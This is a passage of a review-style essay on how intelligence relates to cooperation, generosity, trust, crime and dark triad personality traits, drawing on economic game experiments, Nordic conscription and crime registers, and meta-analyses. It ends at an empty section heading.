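Kanazawa and Fontaine, in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013), tested 68 people, most of them students at the London School of Economics. Each sat alone in a room and chose "green" (cooperate) or "red" (defect). If both players chose green, each earned 3; if both chose red, each earned 1. If they chose differently, the player who chose red earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Of the 38 people who scored at or below the median on an intelligence test, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of the 30 who scored above it.

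That is 20 of 38 people in the less able group and 11 of 30 in the abler one. At the less able group's rate, 16 of the 30 would have cooperated, so the gap is about five people. Chance alone produces gaps of that size fairly often in groups this small. Kanazawa and Fontaine also analysed the IQ scores without splitting people into two groups, and found that 15 more points went with nearly halved odds of cooperating. That result is statistically significant by the usual test, but only narrowly.

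They argue that humans evolved in conditions where almost nobody dealt anonymously with a stranger they would never meet again, and that more intelligent people find it easier to grasp such an unfamiliar situation. They don't argue that intelligence makes people selfish. Some participants chose while facing a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. Although he couldn't see them, 56% of these participants cooperated, compared with 35% of those who faced a blank screen. The video seemed to affect lower scorers much more, but the sample was too small to establish the difference.

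Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues looked for consistently selfish people in the suburbs of Tokyo. *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014) reports that 31 of 446 residents kept all the money for themselves in every round of several games. These 31 had high IQs and tended to think before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish but chose on impulse.

Yamagishi and colleagues described the first group as typical members of the social and economic elite. The blogger Neuroskeptic thought this was overblown in *Spotted at last* (2014), because the group's average IQ was 107, about 10 points above that of the other participants. If IQ varies as much within each group as it does in the general population, a randomly chosen member of the selfish group would outscore a randomly chosen other participant about 68% of the time. This difference is real, but it concerns the most selfish 7% of the sample.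 Among the other 93%, people with higher ability could still give slightly more.

### When confusion looks like kindness

A player who misunderstands a one-shot game can easily look generous. In a public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, which is also the minimum, so a selfish player who makes a mistake can only give too much. If lower scorers make more mistakes, they will seem more generous than they are.

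This is a problem for the London result. The lower-scoring group cooperated 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen between green and red at random. Kanazawa and Fontaine don't report checking whether the players understood the payoffs. Some of the 20 cooperators may have been kind, while others may have felt watched or been guessing.

*Smart or Selfish* (Lohse, 2014) describes an experiment at the University of Heidelberg designed to measure this confusion. The 284 students took the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores correlate with those on broader ability tests, but they also depend on whether a person bothers to check their first answer.

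In the basic version of the game, 108 students played once in anonymous groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens and earned €0.20 for every token kept. A token in the common fund paid €0.10 to every member of the group, so it created €0.40 in total but left its owner €0.10 worse off. Each student earned €4 if all four kept everything and €8 if all four contributed everything. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned €10.

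Students who got all three questions wrong contributed 44% of their tokens on average, and those who got all three right contributed 73%. The correlation between score and contribution was 0.34, whereas the one in London was negative. Most of the difference came from people who contributed everything. They made up 15% of the lowest scorers and 50% of the highest. The share who contributed nothing was about the same at every score.

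Another 64 students played with a computer program instead of the other three members. Lohse told them that the program's contributions were already fixed and that nobody would receive its earnings. Contributing now cost them money and helped no other player, but half of them still contributed something. The lowest scorers gave 36% of their tokens and everyone else gave about 25%.

The lowest scorers thus gave people only 8 percentage points more than they gave a machine, a difference that Lohse could not distinguish from chance. The highest scorers gave people nearly 50 points more, so their contributions look like real generosity towards the other players. It is much harder to tell how kind the lowest scorers were, partly because only about one student in six got every question wrong, roughly 18 in the basic game and 11 in the computer game. Random choices would also average 50%, and whether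 that looks generous depends on how much the players being compared with the lowest scorers contribute.

Lohse partly addressed this problem by asking students afterwards which contribution would have earned them the most, and paying them for a right answer. Only 55% knew that it was zero. Among them, higher scorers still gave more in the basic game, by about 14 percentage points for each extra correct answer on the test. So confusion doesn't seem to explain the Heidelberg result, although it may well explain some of the London one.

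It is less clear why the more able students gave more. Lohse suggests they may expect to earn more in future, which would make a few euros easier to give away. Some players may also have treated the game like everyday life, where people meet again.

Confusion can also look like fairness. Many players contribute more when others in their group do, and researchers often take this as a sign that these players want to do their share. PsyPost describes an experiment in which the pattern was no longer significant once players had more information about what their groupmates earned. Some players had probably been copying the others because they weren't sure what to do.

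### Answering kindness with kindness

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company, a much larger and less academic sample than the others. The trainees took a Raven test and played a one-shot, sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player had $5. The first could send all of it or none, and the second could then send back anything from $0 to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. Every trainee decided what to do as first player, and what to do as second player if they received money and if they received none.

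Higher scorers were slightly more likely to send the $5 as first player (r = 0.07). But second players who received money sent back $3.73 on average, which was doubled to $7.46, so sending $5 was profitable on average. The link with test scores weakened once Burks and colleagues allowed for people's attitudes to risk and what they expected to get back.

The second player had nothing to gain from returning money. Higher scorers returned somewhat more than lower scorers after receiving $5 (r = 0.09), but less after receiving nothing (r = -0.17). By the rough conversion in the first section, the higher-scoring of two trainees would return more than the other about 53% of the time after receiving $5 and about 44% of the time after receiving nothing.

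Both tendencies are weak, and the stronger one is towards giving less. An unconditionally kind person would return something whether or not their partner had trusted them, and a purely selfish person would never return anything. The abler trainees came closer to reciprocity, rewarding a partner who had trusted them and withholding money from one who hadn't. Here too, guessing could contribute to the pattern. Someone who picked an amount at random would return $2.50 on average whatever the first player did, which is less than trainees usually gave a kind partner and probably more than they usually gave an unkind one.

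Kanazawa and Fontaine cite an experiment with Chinese schoolchildren that may fit with this. The more intelligent children were no more generous than their classmates in ordinary dictator and public goods games, but they were more generous in a bargaining game in which the two players swapped roles.

### Ability and mode of thinking

A separate line of research tests whether people are more generous when they act on intuition than when they stop to think. This is a different question from whether abler people are more generous. Ability is a fairly stable difference between people, while an experimenter can change how the same person thinks by imposing a time limit or a distracting task. People of any ability can act on impulse or think for a long time. Even if reflection made everybody more selfish, abler people would not necessarily be more selfish, because their intuitions might differ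 too.

The psychologist David Rand proposed that intuition favours behaviour that usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and cheating harms their reputations. Reflection then adjusts behaviour to the situation. If so, stopping to think should reduce cooperation in one-shot games, where cooperating costs money, and make little difference in games where it can pay. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found this pattern. Pushing people towards intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points, a relative increase of 17.3%, when cooperating did not pay, and had no significant effect when it could.

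In 2020, another team pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, including most of those in Rand's analysis. They kept only one-shot games in which everybody chose at the same time. They also counted participants who had ignored the instructions, for example by answering after the time limit. Rand had left these people out of his main estimate, which can bias the result. If people who decide quickly are already more generous, removing the slow ones from the group told to hurry will make hurry appear to cause generosity.

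The effect shrank to 2.2 percentage points, and even that depended on six experiments in which researchers told participants to rely on emotion rather than reason. Without those experiments, the effect was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. The instructions raised cooperation by about 15 points more than time pressure did, but participants may well have taken them as a request to be nice, so the six experiments are weak evidence about intuition.

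Most of the support for Rand's conclusion therefore disappears. Rand replied that badly designed studies had diluted a real effect, but the team found no sign that effects were larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions. An effect of about 1 percentage point could still exist, but detecting it in a single experiment would take about 50,000 people.

Lohse's experiment also included a version in which 112 students had only seven seconds to decide. The link between test scores and contributions disappeared (r = -0.02). High scorers with the time limit gave less than those without it, while the limit made no detectable difference among low scorers. In this sample, high scorers' generosity seems to have depended on having time to think, which is the opposite of what Rand's theory predicts.

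The cognitive reflection test partly measures the habit of stopping to think, so the original link may be due as much to that habit as to ability. Among students who understood the game, those with better school grades also contributed more, which is some evidence that ability itself matters, though the link was weak. In Tokyo, however, the most selfish players were among the people who thought carefully and had high IQs. Reflection probably helps people act on what they already care about, whether or not they care about the other player.

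### How large the differences are

For comparison, Thielmann and colleagues pooled 770 studies that related 51 personality traits to behaviour in six economic games, including the four described here. Across all games, the average correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.26. Even a correlation of 0.26 leaves many exceptions, although the traits included some, such as empathy, that most people would expect to affect generosity strongly.

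The trainee drivers' correlations of 0.09 and -0.17 are therefore ordinary for this kind of research. Lohse's correlation of 0.34 is larger than the average for any of the 51 traits, which is a reason to suspect it overstates the true link. With 108 students, the true correlation could easily be from about 0.16 to 0.50, and the lower end is more plausible.

### Charity, voting and cars in Sweden

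Laboratory experiments on ability and giving have had mixed results. An earlier draft of *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) lists nine previous experiments, of which four found that abler people gave less, three found that they gave more and two found no link. Elinder and Erixson instead looked for a link in official records, using data on 1.2 million Swedes.

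Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 took an ability test at 18 or 19, when they enlisted for compulsory military service. Elinder and Erixson matched the scores with records showing whether each man had made a registered gift of at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, whether he had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and whether anyone in his household had owned a car that could run on ethanol, gas, biodiesel or electricity. These records don't depend on what people say about themselves, and a donor to a distant charity has little chance of getting a favour in return.

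According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), a standard deviation of intelligence, or 15 IQ points, raised the likelihood of donating by 40%, of voting by 31% and of owning such a car by 14%. The draft has almost identical figures and more detail:

| Behaviour | Extra men per 100, for 15 more IQ points | Relative increase | Approximate correlation | Relative increase within twin pairs |
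|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 7.1 | 41% | 0.19 | 26% |
| Voting | 12.8 | 30% | 0.26 | 11% |
| Low-emission car | 1.7 | 14% | 0.05 | 13% |

The correlations can be calculated from the other figures. If 7.1 percentage points is a 41% increase, then about 17% of the men gave. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.38 when p is 0.17. Dividing 0.071 by 0.38 gives a correlation of about 0.19. This is within the range that Thielmann and colleagues found for personality in games, even though a 41% increase sounds large.

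The draft also compares 5,890 pairs of male twins, which removes the influence of the upbringing they share. The difference associated with 15 IQ points fell from 7.6 percentage points among twins in general to 4.7 within pairs for charity, and from 12.9 to 4.8 for voting. Much of the link for charity, and most of it for voting, seems to come from family background and other things that twins share. The rest could still reflect genes, because the pairs include fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than ordinary siblings. Random error in the test does not seem to explain the drop, since Elinder and Erixson found nearly the same results when they corrected for it.

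It is harder to tell whether these acts show concern for others. Elinder and Erixson claim only that the three behaviours have a prosocial element, not that they are mainly prosocial. People may choose a low-emission car to save on fuel or impress the neighbours, and this choice had the weakest link with ability of the three. Voting takes some knowledge of what is at stake, and fewer than half of Swedish voters turned out for this election. People who follow politics may vote because they enjoy it or want their own side to win.

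Charitable giving is the best of the three measures, but the records leave out coins in a collecting tin, anonymous gifts and hours spent looking after a sick neighbour. Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people might be equally or more helpful in other ways, such as volunteering. The state also refunded a quarter of larger gifts, up to a limit, which could have encouraged people who understood the tax rules to give. This probably mattered little, because charities, not donors, reported the gifts, and donations did not cluster at the amount needed to qualify for a refund.

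Income is another possible explanation, since 200 kronor is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. In the Swedish draft, however, adding income, education, marriage and children to the twin comparison barely changed the estimates. According to the published abstract, "most of the relationship remains" after controls. So money and schooling don't seem to account for the whole link, but these measures can't capture every effect of wealth or education, such as who a person's friends are and which causes those friends support.

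Elinder and Erixson also matched test scores to a survey in which 581 men rated their own altruism. Men who scored 15 IQ points higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average. This fits the other results, but people who are good at tests may also be good at recognising the admirable answer.

### Trust in strangers

Generalised trust is the belief that strangers are mostly trustworthy. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. In the United States, Noah Carl and Francesco Billari found that people with larger vocabularies were more likely to trust others, even after allowing for education and income. In Britain, Patrick Sturgis and colleagues followed people born in 1958 and 1970 and found that those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 or 11 were more trusting as adults. Because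 the tests came decades before the trust question, adult trust cannot have caused the higher scores.

Trust is a belief about other people, though, so a trusting person isn't necessarily generous. More intelligent people tend to live in safer places and may meet fewer people who cheat them. They may also judge strangers more accurately. The trainee drivers guessed on average that half of first players would send their $5, when 67% actually did. Higher scorers guessed a larger share, which was closer to the truth.

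The top quarter of scorers erred in the other direction in one case, underestimating how much money people would return to a partner who had sent them nothing. Higher scorers themselves tended to return less in that situation.

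## Intelligence and crime

Crime records cover whole populations and include offences that do far more harm than keeping a few euros from a stranger in a laboratory experiment. Records from the Nordic countries are especially useful because researchers can match young men's enlistment test scores with court and police registers. The finding that people with lower scores have more convictions is old and well supported. Researchers agree much less about why this is, or whether it holds for crimes that require skill or a position of trust.

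### How large the gap is

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, studied violent crime convictions between 1973 and 2009 among 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. They counted offences such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual offences. Of the 238,390 men in their sample of full brothers, 6.6% had at least one such conviction, and these men scored about 10 IQ points lower on average than the rest. A randomly chosen man with a violent conviction would score below a randomly chosen man without one about 70% of the time.

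Frisell and colleagues' model of these men implies that about 11.5% of those with an IQ of 85 had a violent conviction, compared with 5.7% at an IQ of 100 and 2.5% at 115. The relative differences are large, but nearly nine in ten men with an IQ of 85 had no violent conviction. The correlation between IQ and violent conviction is about -0.18, similar in size to the one between ability and charitable giving in Sweden.

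In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), Joseph Schwartz and colleagues found a comparable pattern in Finland. They matched the test scores of 21,513 men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. The army reported ability in nine bands, and men in the lowest three were 3.6 times as likely as men in the top three to have a felony conviction by age 21, according to a passage quoted by Thompson in *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015). The differences were about as large on the other measures of offending, and they varied little between verbal, mathematical and spatial tests.

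The gap is even wider in Norway, at least between the lowest and highest ability bands. *Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) used police charges, which cover more offences than convictions do. In each of the five birth years studied, between 22% and 25% of men had been charged by the age of 23. The peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest band than in the highest, depending on the crime. The gap was largest for theft and violence and smallest for alcohol and drug offences.

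Smaller studies give offenders a longer series of tests. Hutten and colleagues pooled 101 of these studies, published between 2000 and March 2025, with 12,789 participants. Offenders scored 0.44 standard deviations lower on average than people who had not offended, equivalent to 6 or 7 points on an IQ scale. The gap was smallest in tests of perception and movement (0.24) and largest in language (0.53) and social cognition (0.56), which includes reading other people's feelings and intentions. But the gap largely disappeared when offenders were compared with clinical patients who had not offended. Low scores may therefore be a sign of problems that offenders share with many patients, most of whom commit no crimes.

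### A line or a curve

Offending might fall steadily as ability rises or be most common somewhere in the middle, and either pattern could produce an average gap. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, analysed an American survey of young people and found less offending at both low and high IQs than in between.

The Finnish pattern was mostly linear, with small bends at both ends. Men in the lowest band offended slightly less than those in the next one up. Thompson suggests that carers supervise some of these men, who therefore have fewer chances to break the law. The sample may also be missing many low-scoring men. A commenter on Thompson's post pointed out that only conscripts take the test, which excludes men who were exempted or chose civilian service. About 30,000 boys were born in Finland in 1987, so roughly three in ten are missing. In Sweden, where the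 army tested a larger share of men, violent convictions became more common all the way down to the lowest scores.

In Finland, offending levelled off or rose slightly in the highest-scoring band. A nine-band scale like this one puts about 4% of people in the top band, which would be some 860 of these men. Few of them had convictions, so a handful more or fewer could explain the levelling off or rise. Even if the rise is real, crime in this band is still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores, according to Schwartz, whom Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes* quotes.

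### Ability as protection for youths at risk

Some children are much more likely than others to become offenders, for example because a parent has a criminal record. In 2016, criminologists pooled 15 studies that followed people over time to see whether above-average intelligence protects such children more than others. They reported a stronger protective association for high-risk youths (odds ratio 2.32) than for low-risk youths (1.33).

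The odds of staying out of crime are the number of people who stay out divided by the number who offend. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose that half of the less able high-risk youths offend, and a fifth of the less able low-risk youths:

| Group | Offenders per 100, lower ability | Odds of staying out | Odds ratio | Odds of staying out, higher ability | Offenders per 100, higher ability |
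|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk youths | 50 | 50/50 = 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 30 |
| Low-risk youths | 20 | 80/20 = 4 | 1.33 | 5.32 | 16 |
| High-risk youths, rarer offence | 2 | 98/2 = 49 | 2.32 | 114 | 0.9 |

An odds ratio of 2.32 means that more able youths are about 2.32 times less likely to offend only when the offence is rare, as in the last row. In the first row, their risk is two fifths lower, at 30% instead of 50%.

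The estimate for low-risk youths is uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from 0.88, a slightly harmful effect, to 2.01. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but a much larger study of Swedish men has since cast doubt on it. Among the 495,109 men who had a parent with a conviction, those in the top ability bands had conviction rates 60 to 82% lower than those in the bottom bands, depending on the type of crime. The pattern was much the same among 847,677 men whose parents had no convictions. Higher ability seems to go with less crime in both kinds of family, although the same relative difference means a much larger difference in the number of offenders where crime is common.

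### Offenders who escape the police

Registers contain only the offenders whom the police catch, so they overstate the link between low ability and crime if more able offenders escape more often. This could explain the whole Finnish result only if less able offenders were 3.6 times as likely to be convicted as more able ones. If they were twice as likely, the true ratio would still be a substantial 1.8.

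Self-reports of offending can help test whether low IQ is linked to crime only because less able offenders are more likely to be caught. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared three groups of 13-year-olds from a New Zealand birth cohort: delinquents known to the police, delinquents with no police record and children with no history of delinquency. The IQs of the two delinquent groups did not differ significantly, and both groups scored lower than the other children, so the police had not simply picked out the less able delinquents. Other self-report surveys also find a link between offending and low ability, but their results may be skewed because some people are better than others at judging what to keep quiet about.

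Findings about 13-year-olds may not apply to adults, who commit more serious offences and have more reason to plan them. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) used data from an American study that followed teenagers into adulthood. Among people who had committed crimes, those with higher verbal scores were more likely to have avoided arrest. Frisell and colleagues also think their own result is probably due in part to less able offenders being easier to identify and doing worse under questioning and in court. Differences in detection therefore probably exaggerate the link between lower intelligence and crime in adult registers, but the self-reports suggest they are unlikely to be its only cause.

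### Comparing brothers

Poverty seems too weakly related to crime to explain much of the link between low scores and crime. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites a 1978 meta-analysis of 35 studies in which the correlation between social class and crime averaged only -0.09. If a third factor is the only reason two measures are correlated, their correlation equals the product of its correlations with each. If class correlated with ability at 0.4, it would therefore account for a correlation of about -0.04 between ability and crime, much weaker than the -0.18 found in Sweden.

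However, class is only a rough guide to what happens in a home. Mears and Cochran also warn that adjusting for class may not work properly, because it is spread so unevenly across the IQ range. If hardly any children with very low scores come from rich homes, there are too few to compare with the many who come from poor ones.

In the Swedish team's model, each step up the army's nine-point intelligence scale, worth 7.5 IQ points, lowered a man's propensity to violent crime by 0.19 standard deviations. The usual adjustments, for household income, having a single mother and the size of the town, reduced this only to 0.18. The team then compared brothers, who share much that isn't recorded in a census, such as how their parents treated them.

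The figure fell to 0.10 among full brothers, compared with 0.13 among half-brothers who grew up together and 0.16 among half-brothers who grew up apart, so the link weakened as brothers shared more of their upbringing. If a man of average ability has a 5.7% chance of a violent conviction, the figure for full brothers implies a chance of about 8.3% for a brother 15 points below him and 3.7% for a brother 15 points above. The corresponding rates in the whole population were 11.5% and 2.5%.

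Random error in the test explains some of this drop. Suppose error makes up 10% of the spread in scores. Comparing full brothers removes the 49% of the spread they share, but none of the error, because one brother's lucky guesses don't help the other. Error then makes up 10 of the remaining 51 percentage points, or about 20%. With no confounding, the brothers' figure would be about 0.17, or 0.14 if the test were somewhat less reliable. The actual 0.10 is lower than either, so family background also explains part of the drop. After correcting for the error, roughly 60 to 70% of the original link remains.

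The association that remains when brothers are compared is not necessarily the effect of intelligence itself. Comparing brothers reduces the influence of a third factor only if brothers are more alike in that factor than in intelligence. Full brothers' intelligence test scores correlate at 0.49. Brothers are about equally similar in direct genetic effects, so the comparison leaves the influence of those effects roughly unchanged. The same is true of impulsiveness, which is about as heritable as intelligence.

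Some evidence suggests that some of the same genes may affect both intelligence and crime. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History* describes a study of over a million Swedish men, in which the sons of men with criminal records had lower intelligence scores. The researchers attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share, rather than to the fathers' behaviour.

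### School, self-control and earnings

If low ability leads to crime, it may do so indirectly. A boy who struggles at school may stop attending, fall in with other truants and start stealing with them. Researchers often test this by comparing boys with similar school records. If the link between ability and crime shrinks, school may be one of the steps between them, so the smaller link doesn't show that the original one was spurious. Frisell and colleagues add that this comparison can introduce bias, because bad behaviour also harms schoolwork.

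One American study of 13-year-old boys found that school performance accounted for the link between low intelligence scores and delinquency among Black boys but not among white boys. The researchers also examined whether delinquent boys score badly because they don't try. The link remained after they adjusted for race, class and how motivated the boys had seemed during the test.

*Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes* followed 411 boys in a British study. Low verbal scores at 14 or 15 predicted fighting and property crime at 21 or 22, even after adjusting for school performance, truancy, impulsiveness, delinquent friends and non-verbal intelligence. Attitudes seemed to explain the link, because lower-scoring boys were more likely to approve of aggression in their late teens. But the Finnish study found no distinct role for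 verbal ability, so the specific link to verbal scores may not hold elsewhere.

Impulsiveness plausibly helps explain the link between lower intelligence and crime. Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* lists self-control and attention to long-term consequences among the likely reasons for the Finnish pattern. Impulsiveness would also fit the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where lower scorers more often took a small gain and lost a profitable partnership. But the British result suggests that impulsiveness, at least as far as the researchers could measure it, does not fully explain the link.

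Galloway and Pudney show that the pattern could arise even if everyone had the same self-control and the same morals. In their model, a young person weighs the proceeds of a crime against the chance of getting caught and the damage a criminal record would do to a lawful career. Suppose that a burglary brings in €5,000, that the police catch one burglar in five, and that a record costs a tenth of all later earnings. A burglar who expects to earn €200,000 from lawful work would lose an average of €4,000, which is less than the burglary brings in, but one who expects to earn €400,000 would lose an average of €8,000. If abler people expect to earn more, they therefore have less reason to commit the crime.

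By the same reasoning, if an abler burglar has only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the expected loss falls to €4,000 and burglary pays for that person too. A talent for evading the police would therefore keep abler offenders out of the registers and also give abler people more reason to offend. The missing offenders would make the recorded link between low intelligence and crime look stronger than the true one, while the added incentive would weaken the true link and could even reverse it.

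The Norwegian data do not test this model directly. Galloway and Pudney adjusted for the parents' education, employment, divorces and deaths, the mother's age and where the family lived. The ability band with the highest risk of a first charge still had 4.7 times the risk of the lowest-risk band for alcohol offences and minor theft, 7.7 times for violence and 9.3 times for serious theft. The large ratio for serious theft fits the model. Violence seldom brings in money, so its ratio is harder to explain by earnings alone, although a conviction for assault can also ruin a career.

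If more intelligent people avoid burglary because a conviction would end their well-paid careers, their clean records show prudence, and that prudence would not stop them from committing a crime that was safe or lucrative enough.

### Crimes that need skill or position

In the burglary example, everyone steals the same amount, but a more skilful fraudster may well steal more. If a more able person could take €10,000, the gain would exceed the expected loss of €8,000. Embezzlement and corruption also require access to other people's money or authority over their affairs, which more able people are more likely to have. These are good reasons to doubt that results for theft and assault apply to these crimes.

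The large register studies cannot settle how intelligence relates to economic crime. Frisell and colleagues counted only violent offences. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few to analyse. The Finnish records stop at age 21, when hardly anyone controls a company's accounts. All three studies also use test scores from military service, so they cannot show how intelligence relates to crime among women.

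In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson (2016) compared the self-reported crimes of 465 people with an average IQ of 149 to those of a control group of 756 people with an average IQ of 115. Both groups answered questions about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of them.

The white-collar offences in the questions included manipulating financial accounts, insider trading, misreporting tax, forging a signature, computer hacking and copying copyrighted material. The share of people who admitted to at least one was a little over half at the bottom of the IQ range and rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10 IQ points. The registers show the opposite pattern for theft and violence. However, someone who had only copied a cassette counts the same as someone who had falsified a company's books, so the trend may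 be weak evidence about serious fraud.

The sample is a bigger problem, because most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people who score in the top 0.1%, and people who join may differ from others who are equally clever. The rest were students at elite universities and a few prisoners. The controls were students on a distance-learning course, and none were prisoners. Oleson surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the controls in 2004. Marvelli (2017) notes in a review of *Criminal Genius* that the controls were themselves above average, so we can't learn anything about people with low scores by comparing the two groups.

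Oleson also had to estimate some people's IQs from their education or occupation. This could distort the white-collar trend in particular. An investment banker, for example, would get a high IQ estimate because of a job that also provides the chance to trade on inside information.

Oleson also could not verify most of the confessions. One interviewee claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders. The high-IQ group reported fewer convictions per offence than the controls. This fits the American evidence on arrests, but it could also be because some of them invented or exaggerated their crimes. Oleson concludes that elites are just as likely as anyone else to lie, cheat and steal. The survey is better evidence that some very intelligent people commit serious crimes than it is of how many do.

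One prisoner's case illustrates the earnings argument. In *High-IQ Crime*, Oleson quotes a former management consultant who had committed no offence before losing a well-paid job. Unemployed at 43, the consultant did what the account calls a feasibility study, then robbed three banks and was caught at the third. Many other interviewees said they felt isolated, and Oleson suspects that very high intelligence can weaken the ties to family, work and community that keep most people within the law. But Quartz also quotes the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, who says a fair amount of research finds nothing unusual about the social skills of highly intelligent people.

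Data are scarcest for rare crimes that do enormous damage. Conviction counts give shoplifting the same weight as emptying a pension fund. If one person in a million commits a certain crime, even the Swedish sample of 700,514 men would contain fewer than one offender on average. Such studies therefore can't establish whether the people behind the largest frauds or the deadliest attacks are more intelligent than average. They also can't rule out that more intelligent people offend less often but do more harm when they do.

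## Callous and manipulative personality traits

A colleague who takes credit for other people's work, or a nephew who flatters a lonely aunt for her money, may never appear in court records. Personality researchers look for such people by measuring how willing someone is to use others. In 2002, the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped three traits of this kind as the "dark triad".

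Machiavellianism is a cold, calculating approach to other people, with few firm moral standards. Narcissism is a feeling of superiority that comes with bragging and a wish to dominate. Psychopathy combines superficial charm and deceit with a lack of remorse or empathy, and often with impulsiveness and crime. All three traits are matters of degree, and most people's scores are unremarkable.

Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires. *Evil geniuses?* (Dolan, 2018) quotes one item for Machiavellianism, the statement that it is sensible to remember things about people that could be used against them later. The more strongly a person agrees with such statements, the higher the score. In prisons, researchers mostly use the Psychopathy Checklist. A trained rater interviews the prisoner, reads the prisoner's files and gives a score from 0 to 40. Many studies classify anyone who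 scores 30 or more as a psychopath.

Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism overlap. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026), which combines earlier meta-analyses, reports a correlation of 0.58 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissism correlates with each of them at about 0.35. People who score high on any of the three also tend to score low on agreeableness.

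### Two opposite predictions

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) describes two hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that more intelligent people are more exploitative. Manipulating people takes skill, and a clever person may be better at avoiding the usual consequences of treating others badly, such as lost friends and a ruined reputation. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people are more exploitative, because they can't get what they want by more respectable means.

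Both hypotheses have some plausible support. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the classic description of psychopaths in 1941, listed "good intelligence" among their features. But psychopathic people commit more crimes, and offenders have lower average test scores.

The evil genius hypothesis also assumes that people who try to manipulate others are good at it. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, points out that wanting to carry out a complicated scheme doesn't make anyone able to, and sees no convincing evidence that people with high Machiavellianism scores plan their behaviour carefully. The combined data from 2026 also count against the hypothesis, since people who did better on performance tests of emotional intelligence tended to be less Machiavellian (r = -0.31) and less psychopathic (r = -0.23). If manipulation depends on reading other people's feelings,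 many manipulators seem poorly equipped for it, though their scores may also be lower because they care less about giving the sensitive answer.

### The pooled results

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, almost all from the United States and Canada. They left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. The average correlations between ability and the three traits ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero.

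Results varied between samples, so O'Boyle and colleagues tested whether they depended on the participants' age, the share of men, whether the participants were students and which ability test they took. Seven of the twelve comparisons, four for each of the three traits, were significant. Higher ability went with slightly more Machiavellianism among students (r = 0.08) but slightly less among people outside universities (r = -0.04). Ability was also more strongly linked to Machiavellianism and narcissism in younger samples. But all of these differences come from few studies, and O'Boyle and colleagues say they need replication.

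Michels collected 143 studies, including many of prisoners. The averages were again close to zero:

| Trait | Correlation with ability | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 2,634 |
| Psychopathy | -0.08 | 34,253 |

Only the result for psychopathy was statistically significant. Verbal and non-verbal tests gave similar results, although manipulators might be expected to be especially good with words or at abstract planning. Michels found no sign that researchers had held back unwelcome results. Few of the studies were mainly about the link between these traits and intelligence, so researchers had little reason to hide a correlation of zero.

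Results for psychopathy varied between studies, and it is hard to tell why. Researchers mostly use the checklist in prisons and questionnaires elsewhere, so different results for prisoners and students could equally be due to the different methods.

Michels found a stronger negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy than the larger meta-analysis did. Michels obtained the original data from seven studies that used the checklist, with 966 people in total. The correlation was around -0.1 in most of the separate studies but -0.32 in the combined data. Michels suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. The combined correlation could also be stronger because the studies recruited very different groups. Suppose the inmates of one institution average 30 on the checklist with an IQ of 88, and those of another average 20 with an IQ of 98. Combining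 them would produce a negative correlation even if intelligence and psychopathy were unrelated within each institution. The larger meta-analysis is probably a better guide, but the true correlation could be somewhat stronger than -0.08.

The combined data from 2026 give correlations of 0.03 for Machiavellianism, 0.01 for narcissism and -0.06 for psychopathy. These figures come from earlier meta-analyses, so they add little independent evidence.

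### The parts of psychopathy

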